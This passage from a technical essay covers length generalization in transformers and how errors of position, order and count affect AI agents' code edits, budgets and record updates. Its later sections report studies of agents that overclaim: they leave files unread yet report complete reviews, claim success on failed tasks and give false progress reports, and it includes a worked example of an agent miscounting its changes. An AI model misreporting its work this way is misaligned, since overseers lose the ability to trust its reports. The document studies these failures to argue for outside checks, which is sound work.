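RoPE avoids this problem because its scores depend only on distance, and short distances, such as one token back, occur in every training text. But distances can also be new. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested new distances without new positions by keeping the context at 256 tokens. In training, the models had to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at other delays, most of all with RoPE.

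Even the RoPE head in Singh and colleagues' test dropped to 83% at 48 tokens, although it gave the right token the most attention on average in every run and at every length. The rule had transferred, but softmax had to divide the attention among more tokens. This is attention dilution, the same effect that lowered the weight on the newest blood-pressure reading as older ones accumulated. In a text of $L$ tokens, the measured weight on the right token was close to

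$$a(L) = \frac{1}{0.82 + 0.022\,(L-1)}$$

This gives 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48, and at 500 it would give 0.08.

As with counting, the gap between the target's score and the other tokens' scores has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Multiplying every score by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, makes the gap grow this way. If every other token originally scored at least $g$ below the target, their combined weight is then at most about $n^{1-g}$ times the target's, a ratio that shrinks as the text grows if $g$ is greater than 1.

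A model may also learn a shortcut that fits only short inputs. If no training list contains more than ten teas, the rules "give the number of teas" and "give the number of teas, but never more than 10" produce the same answers in training. Zhou and colleagues' counting model did not generalise at all when every training sequence had the same length. Stopping after a fixed number of tokens would have fitted that data perfectly.

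Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show why adding more short examples may not be enough. They study idealised transformers with limited numerical precision and no positional encoding. For any two of these, there is a length $C$ such that if they agree on every input up to $C$, they agree on all inputs. If the training inputs are shorter than this, two different rules may fit them equally well. Just above $C$, the two transformers may differ on very few random inputs, so the number of examples that guarantees success grows like $s^C$, where $s$ is the number of different symbols. With two symbols and $C = 20$, $s^C$ is about a million. Making the examples longer can therefore help far more than adding examples, and the team's experiments supported this.

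### The theory of short programs

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP is a programming language designed around the operations of a transformer. Each line of a program takes up at most one layer, and can either transform each token separately or use attention to gather information from earlier tokens. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L, the version they consider learnable, also restricts how programs use positions. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't, for example, divide a position by two. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out shorter programs that are wrong on long inputs.

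Models can learn to copy strings longer than those in training when no symbol repeats. To copy "a c d b", a model that has just written "d" can find the earlier "d" and write the symbol that followed it. An induction head does this, and it works at any length. In "a b a a b", both "a" and "b" follow an "a", so the model has to calculate which position it has reached. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, while models trained on strings made from only two symbols failed on longer ones. Models also generalised to longer inputs when sorting and when finding the most frequent symbol. On addition and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd, their accuracy fell to chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

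C-RASP is a more precisely defined language, in which a program gathers information by counting the earlier tokens that meet some condition. Majority, which asks whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s, needs two such counts:

$$C_1(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : x_j = 1\,], \qquad C_0(i) = \#\,[\,j \le i : x_j = 0\,]$$

The answer is yes if $C_0 \le C_1$ at the last token. Attention computes averages rather than counts, but dividing both counts by the same length doesn't change which is larger.

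*A Formal Framework* proves a version of the conjecture for C-RASP. It assumes a learner that always chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to length $n/2$. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the transformer it chooses is correct on inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. The theorem doesn't give a value for "large enough", and ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest solution. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also cautions that training may not easily find a solution just because a short program exists.

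The paper proves that the theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. If the input is split into two halves of $N$ tokens each, then in every solution the theorem covers, the amount of information needed from the first half to process the second grows only with $\log N$. But copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them. Doubling the string doubles this requirement, while $\log N$ grows only by a constant.

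| Task | What the model has to do | C-RASP's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Compare two counts | Generalises |
| Copying without repeats | Find the earlier copy of the current symbol | Generalises |
| Copying with repeats | Calculate the matching position | Fails |
| Addition | Match up digits and carry | Fails |
| Indexing | Return the symbol at any requested position | Fails |

The paper's experiments trained models with a learned position table on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, 13 can be solved by a C-RASP program that may use limited information about position. The models generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four. One of those four, deciding whether the last symbol other than filler is a "b", matters for questions about order because it is a minimal version of finding the latest value in a record.

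### Tests of the theory in 2026

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization so far. A broader test supports this but also shows where C-RASP goes wrong. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. For each task, they trained 135 models, covering every combination of three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starting points. Their standard was generous, since a task counted as solved if even one of these models scored at least 90% at every size, after a correction for guessing where needed.

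C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, and the next best theory predicted 10. Models generalised on majority but not on parity or binary addition. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth. It also wrongly predicted failure on a task in which the model had to find the most recent earlier copy of the current symbol and return the symbol after it. C-RASP can't express this search because it has no way to select a token by comparing its content with the current one, but 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding solved the task, and relative encodings did well. *A Formal Framework* tested only learned tables and NoPE, which may be why its models could not reliably find the latest symbol.

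A theory can also correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. C-RASP predicts failure on parity because no C-RASP program computes parity. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained models on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, accuracy on the training data was only 50% to 59%. Only 256 such strings exist, so the immediate obstacle was learning the task at all, even at a fixed length.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, relate the difficulty of a task to how precisely its solution constrains the weights. They calculated what fraction of all weight settings, within fixed bounds, gives the right answer on every input of length $n$. Then they trained single-layer models on up to 51 tokens and tested them at ten times that length. All the models used the $\log n$ scaling, and guessing would give about 50%:

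| Task | Fraction of settings that work | Accuracy at ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | Stays constant | 100% |
| Majority | Shrinks like $1/(n \log n)$ | 82.6% |
| Indexing | Shrinks like $1/n^3$ | 59.6% |
| Parity | Zero for long inputs | Not tested |

Making the input ten times longer leaves about a sixteenth of the working settings for majority and a thousandth for indexing. To return the symbol at position $k$, the indexing head needs a score that peaks at $k$, wherever $k$ is. In a simplified case, the score $\Delta$ places further on differs from the score at $k$ by

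$$2\chi k^2 \Delta - (1-\chi k)\,\Delta^2$$

where $\chi$ is a small error in the weights. With $\chi = 0$ the peak is exactly at $k$. With $\chi = 0.0001$ it is off by 0.16 places at $k = 40$, which does no harm, but by about 17 places at $k = 400$. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that this error no longer grew with the length of the input, accuracy on indexing rose to 85.1%.

These results depend on how position is encoded. The models for the first symbol and for indexing received the position and its square as numbers. Replacing these with a simple sine and cosine lowered accuracy on returning the first symbol from 100% to 55%. The size of the solution set also doesn't perfectly predict accuracy. Adding the same sine and cosine to the majority model makes the fraction shrink faster, yet accuracy was 87.5%, slightly higher than without them.

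### Does NoPE or RoPE generalise better?

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared positional encodings on reasoning and mathematical tasks and found that models with no positional encoding (NoPE) generalised best to longer inputs. Later results partly support this. NoPE also did best on Nevermann and Gros's delayed copying task. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, perplexity rose beyond the training length with both RoPE and NoPE, but it rose less with NoPE.

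In Altabaa and colleagues' larger comparison, no encoding was best on every task. Sine waves generalised when the model had to return a symbol from one of the first 20 positions, and relative encodings generalised when it had to find the most recent copy of a symbol. Only one of the 135 models could match one type of bracket nested to any depth, and it used NoPE. Some tasks need a positional signal in theory too. C-RASP can't determine whether a row of identical symbols has an even length without a signal that repeats at a fixed interval, such as every second position.

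Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, derive part of this pattern for a head that uses position alone. A relative encoding can generalise if the target is always the same number of places back. It fails if that number grows with the text. For example, a model that copies the first half of a text by position has to look back 5 places in a text of 10 tokens and 10 in a text of 20. Absolute encodings suit targets at fixed places, such as the first token. Their score based on this theory separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalised from those that didn't in 2,625 measurements on trained models. The theory leaves out token content, so it doesn't cover sorting or addition. In the paper's tests, a model generalised on an induction task by matching content, where position alone would have failed.

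The choice of tasks can therefore determine which encoding performs best. RoPE reproduces a learned distance exactly at any length, which suits Singh and colleagues' task of copying the previous token. That precision may hurt performance when the distance changes, as in delayed copying. This is only a plausible explanation, because Nevermann and Gros didn't examine how their models found the tokens.

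### Remedies and what they assume

If unfamiliar positions are the problem, training can cover a wider range of them. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) gave the tokens of each training text random position numbers between 0 and 1,000, in ascending order. After training, the model spaces tokens evenly over the same range, so neighbours are 100 apart in a text of 10 tokens and 50 apart in a text of 20. Even if every training text had 10 tokens, the random spacing would have produced gaps of both sizes.

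With randomly spaced position numbers, a model copied texts twice as long as those in training with about 80% accuracy. A model with no position encoding (NoPE) reached only about 20% at 1.5 times the training length. Accuracy with random spacing still fell as texts got longer, and the language models trained this way had only about 100 million parameters. The method also relies on order mattering more than exact distance, because tokens three places apart no longer have a fixed difference in position numbers. Position interpolation did worse in these tests, but it didn't get the further training it normally does.

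Another approach is to give related tokens the same position number, as *Position Coupling* (2024) does for arithmetic. In 54 + 37, the 4 and the 7 share one number, and the 5 and the 3 share another. The distance between matching digits is then zero, however long the numbers are. But the method requires knowing in advance which tokens belong together, and ordinary text has no such fixed alignment.

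Zhou and colleagues achieved something similar with letters. They wrote the problem as "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the answer, 91, in reverse as "b1 a9". The letters let the model match digits by content, and the reversed order lets it work out each carry from the digit it has just written. On problems with the longest possible chains of carries, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly. With the answer in normal order, none generalised to these problems when trained on random numbers. Random numbers rarely produce long chains, so a model can do well in training with a rule that uses only a few digits. After training on chains of all lengths, models could generalise with the answer in normal order too.

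A scratchpad, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, helps when a task requires many operations in sequence. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with the letters a to e and trained the model to write "+ c − d +". The letters mark the 1s, and the signs show whether the number of 1s so far is even (+) or odd (−). Most models trained on more than 35 bits then handled 50 bits perfectly. The method relies on each step being a simple task that works at any length. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they added a scratchpad that was harder to compute than the answer, and accuracy fell.

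*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a model that repeats the same layers more times for harder problems, without writing out intermediate steps. This improved generalization on copying, parity and addition, but the method assumes that a repeated procedure solves the task and that the number of repetitions can grow with the problem.

### From small models to large ones

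Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on most of their tasks with thinking turned off. None reached the 90% standard on majority or indexing with 128 items, although small models learn both tasks. At size 128, at least one pretrained model solved the task of checking whether a list of links contained a particular one, but small models failed to learn this task unless the training data labelled every link in the list.

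Results from small models are an unreliable guide to what a large model can do. Pretrained models differ in their tokenizers and training data, and they learn many tasks at once. Outside researchers also don't know which lengths of each task these models saw in training. A list of 128 bits takes up a tiny part of their context, so failing on one may be unrelated to length generalization.

Large models use the same attention mechanism and also learn from finite data, so the same causes can apply to them. Writing out steps helps them too. With thinking at a medium setting, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions included binary addition, where 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the format, ran out of output tokens. The model also has to read the steps it writes, so a long enough task can still take it beyond the lengths it was trained on.

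## What errors of position, order and count do to AI agents

An agent carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A program around the model, often called the harness, runs the tool calls and adds their results to the model's context. The argument that errors of position, order and count matter for such work has four premises:

1. Agents' work includes steps that need an exact place, order or number.
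2. Models still make mistakes on such steps at the lengths agents reach.
3. The mistakes can pass unnoticed, because a wrong answer looks like a right one and the model's own report is no check on it.
4. The mistakes add up over many steps.

If all four hold, many long runs will contain such an error unless something outside the model catches it. The evidence is uneven, because studies of agents seldom isolate why a run failed.

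### Where agents need an exact place or number

Coding agents constantly need to refer to places in a file. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), an agent delegates reading to a second model, which receives a file with numbered lines and returns the relevant ranges, such as lines 40 to 65. Agents also need to keep track of order, because an agent that reads a file before and after an edit has both versions in its context, and only the later one is current. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that records every event in a run in a log outside the model's context. The model can fetch parts of this log by position, such as the few events before a particular action.

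Agents also need a limit on the number of attempts, but most harnesses count these themselves, so the model doesn't have to. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. Gemini CLI has a limit of 100 turns and Hermes has a budget of 90, and both compute a fingerprint of each tool call to detect repeats. Eight of the eleven have some automatic safeguard against getting stuck, while Claude Code, Codex and Pi have none.

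### Line numbers in code edits

A unified diff, a standard format for code changes, starts each changed passage with a header such as "@@ -40,7 +43,8 @@". Here, the passage takes up 7 lines starting at line 40 in the old file and 8 lines starting at line 43 in the new one. To write the header, a model needs the position of the passage, both line counts, and the number of lines added by earlier changes, which is three in this example. Alternatively, the model can quote the old text and let a program find it.

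Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained the same Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, on several formats. The table gives the average share of editing tasks that it solved on the first attempt:

| How the model writes the change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Line numbers, no surrounding lines | 14.1% |
| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 31.1% |
| Line numbers, three surrounding lines | 33.2% |
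| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Quoted text, shortest unique passage | 45.7% |
| Quoted text, at least three surrounding lines | 54.4% |
| All the code rewritten | **57.1%** |

The test program applied edits in the numbered formats at the stated line without checking the surrounding text, so an edit that was off by one line went into the wrong place. With three surrounding lines, quoting the text did 21 points better than giving line numbers. This is good evidence that wrong numbers cause failed edits, at least in a small model. But the header contains both positions and counts, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Numbering the input lets the model copy a line number instead of working it out, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap. The model still had to count the lines in the passage and adjust for earlier changes.

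Many developers of coding agents have switched from line numbers to text matching to specify where an edit goes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found the same kind of exact-text replacement tool in 5 of 13 agents, and attributes this to a shared discovery that matching text is more reliable.

Quoting the text to be replaced can also fail, because the model has to reproduce it exactly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that first looks for an exact match and then tries eight looser methods, which ignore differences such as indentation. Even an exact quote is ambiguous if the text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) expressed 97 correct edits in several formats, without having a model write them. Search and replace failed on 11, all because of this ambiguity. Unified diffs avoided the problem but needed 17% to 64% more tokens than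 the paper's own format.

Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, gave each line of a file a tag made of its number and a short code computed from its content, such as "22:f1". To identify the line it is editing, the model only has to copy the tag. If the line has changed since the model read the file, the code usually no longer matches and the program rejects the edit. With a two-digit hexadecimal code, a changed line will still match by chance about once in 256 cases.

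Bölük compared three editing tools on 180 repair tasks with 16 models. For most models, tags did at least as well as exact text replacement. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with a patch format and 68.3% with tags, but this difference is weak evidence about line numbers. The patch format came from OpenAI's Codex, and *Inside the Scaffold* groups it with exact text replacement. Bölük blames the failures on models' unfamiliarity with the format's rules.

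### Tokens used and tokens still needed

An agent about to run out of context should save its results and not start anything new. To do this, it needs to count the tokens it has used and forecast how many more it will need.

*Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models how many tokens their prompts contained. For longer prompts, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Including token counts in the prompt improved the models' estimates, especially when the counts appeared near the question. The recurring answers suggest that the models weren't reading an exact position from their activations, though the test examined only their answers.

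In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict how much more of a budget a task will need. They recorded agents doing four kinds of tasks, then showed the same model the record up to a given step and the amount used so far. The model had to give a range for the amount still needed or declare the task impossible. On software tasks that the agents eventually solved, the true amount fell within the range 30% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant. All five models guessed too low more often than too high on every kind of task. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

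Lin and colleagues supplied the running total, so these aren't counting errors. An agent can have an exact total of what it has used and still misjudge how much work is left. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports the same bias in coding agents that predict their token use before they start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated their use, and their predictions were worse without an example.

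A harness or server can easily supply the token count. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 automatically receive an update after each tool call, saying, for example, that they have used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and have 165,000 left. Newer Claude models don't get these updates, but developers can give most of them a token budget with a running countdown. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a budget of 100,000 tokens falls to 95,000, then 88,200, then 81,000 over three requests. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so the server must avoid counting any part twice. The budget is advisory, so developers who need a firm limit have to set one separately.

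*TokenCast* (2026) describes a separate model that predicts how many more tokens an agent will use. Its average error was 14.5% lower than that of the best alternative in each comparison. In replays of recorded runs, using the forecasts to control token use reduced it by 21.3% without lowering the number of completed runs.

A model's estimate of its limit can also affect its work. Anthropic found that some models finish too early when they seem to be nearing the end of their context, a behavior its engineers call "context anxiety". It was strong in Sonnet 4.5 and had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. A miscount may not have been the cause, because Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that receive the exact countdown.

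### Counting the arguments of a tool call

Ait Hou and colleagues come closest to isolating a counting error in an agent's work. They found that Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B often give an even number when counting a list with an odd number of items. In a small pilot with 120 prompts per model, they then presented the same lists as arguments for a tool and asked how many arguments the model would pass.

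The error persisted in both models. Qwen's accuracy was 90 percentage points higher on even lengths than on odd ones, compared with 88 for the ordinary question. Gemma's gap was 20 points, compared with 27. With the items in a paragraph about a warehouse, Gemma's gap was 23 points, while Qwen got most of the even lengths wrong too.

The pilot shows that the error also occurs outside quiz-like questions. It can't show how often agents make the error, because the models didn't call a tool, the lists had at most 15 items and both models are a few generations old. The evidence for longer inputs comes from tests without agents, such as MRCR. On MRCR, the strongest model now makes few errors at a million tokens, but others still make many.

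### Why the errors can pass unnoticed

The sentence "I updated 40 records" looks the same whether or not the number is right. Asking the model again may not help, because a model can give a wrong count even when a probe can read the right one from its activations.

Agents' reports are also unreliable in general. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Runs with misleading reports were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. The agents may have lost track of which files they had read, or simply stopped early.

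*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 75.8% of failures ended with a claim of success. Language models used as judges often accepted these claims, partly because they counted a long series of actions as evidence of success.

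Progress reports during a task can be worse than final ones. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents met a requirement for a final reply 99.0% of the time, but met two requirements for progress reports only 43.7% and 57.4% of the time. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The step was still unfinished, so this failure was not a counting error.

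Tools can also hide errors. *Inside the Scaffold* describes an agent that returns "File is successfully edited" after every edit command and never shows the model the resulting file.

Automatic checks don't help if they test the wrong thing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people looking at its output found about 70% of the silent failures. In some of these failures, the model had turned an error into plausible text for the user. The study covers only one system, and the failures had many causes.

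None of this research isolates errors of position, order or count. But if an agent can leave an unread file out of its report, the report is unlikely to be a reliable way to catch a skipped record.

### How errors add up

The formula for counting in written steps applies to any task in which steps fail independently and one error ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$ is about

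$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 69 steps half the time. With 99.9%, it completes 693.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The prompt listed words with a number for each, and on each turn the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Counting is the special case in which every number is 1. Without thinking, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But after 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes.

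Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because earlier errors led to new ones. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model's earlier answers were either all correct or partly wrong. With a correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, so the formula overestimates their performance.

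Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't have this problem. Thinking also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. The models were much better at either looking up numbers or adding them than at doing both together, so the decline doesn't measure counting alone.

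Errors may also be concentrated in a few hard steps, as *LEAD* (2026) found in long puzzles. If a task has 100 equally hard steps and an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes it 37% of the time. If two steps each fail half the time and the others never fail, the average error rate is still 1%, but the model completes the task only 25% of the time. However, checking only those two steps would catch every error.

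How much harm an error does later depends on the task. Skipping one record leaves the others unaffected, while inserting a line in a file changes the number of every line below it. The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so it is too pessimistic for agents that notice a mistake and can undo it.

### Code, notes, thinking and newer models

An agent can write code to count the items in a list instead of counting them itself, and the code's count will be exact however long the list is. But the code counts only what the agent passes to it. If the task is to count customers who asked for a refund in their own words, a model still has to read each message and decide whether the customer is asking for one.

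An agent can track its progress in written notes so that it doesn't have to find its place again in a long conversation. Anthropic offers a memory tool that stores such notes outside the context. But if the agent marks a record as done without changing it, every later step will start from that mistake. It is safer for the harness to mark records as done, and only after the database confirms each change.

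Thinking improves counting, but training a model to reason is not enough by itself. Ait Hou and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen 32B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Across all the kinds of lists they tested, its accuracy was 39 points higher on even lengths than on odd ones, almost the same gap as in the ordinary version.

The strongest objection is that current models can do far more than most of the models in these studies. When Anthropic's engineers switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, they no longer needed to restart the agent with an empty context. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the work into separate stages. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. This is a customer story on the vendor's own site, but it is consistent with the rapid progress on other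 tests.

This progress mainly weakens the premise that models still make errors at the lengths agents reach. A low error rate can still matter if agents take on longer tasks, and better models don't make an unchecked report more informative. Anthropic's engineers kept a separate agent to test the finished application because they found it easier to make that agent critical than to make the first one critical of its own work. In early runs, the testing agent found real problems and then approved the work anyway, and making it critical enough took several rounds of adjustment.

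### An agent that updates 40 records

Suppose an agent has to update the delivery addresses of 40 customers to the latest one in each customer's file, then report how many records it changed. Even if it handles each customer correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 40 right in only 67% of runs. At 99.9% per customer, it gets all 40 right in 96% of runs.

In one run, customer 12's file contains three addresses, and the agent uses the second, which is an error of order. After customer 22, the context is nearly full and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. The agent then has the wrong item index and skips customer 23. Later it loses its place again and updates customer 31 twice. After 40 successful updates, it reports that it changed 40 records, but it changed only 39.

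| Check | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 40 | Nothing |
| Successful updates in the harness's log | 40 | Nothing, because the repeat makes up for the skip |
| Different customers in the log | 39 | One customer is missing |
| Requested customers who aren't in the log | Customer 23 | Which one is missing |
| Stored addresses that match the latest one on file | 38 | Customers 12 and 23 have the wrong address |

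Counting the updates with code would give the wrong answer here, because it would count calls instead of customers. Comparing the database with the files catches both wrong addresses. It misses the second update for customer 31, which did no harm because the address was the same. If the task had been to refund each customer, customer 31 would have received two refunds, and the harness would need to check the log for repeated customers.

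The harness could prevent the skip and the repeat by giving the agent one customer at a time and marking each one done once the database confirms the change. The agent would then never have to find its place in the list, and a program could write the final count. Choosing the right address is harder to automate. If every address has a date, a program can pick the latest one. But if customer 12 wrote "please ignore my last email", a person or a model has to work out which address to use.
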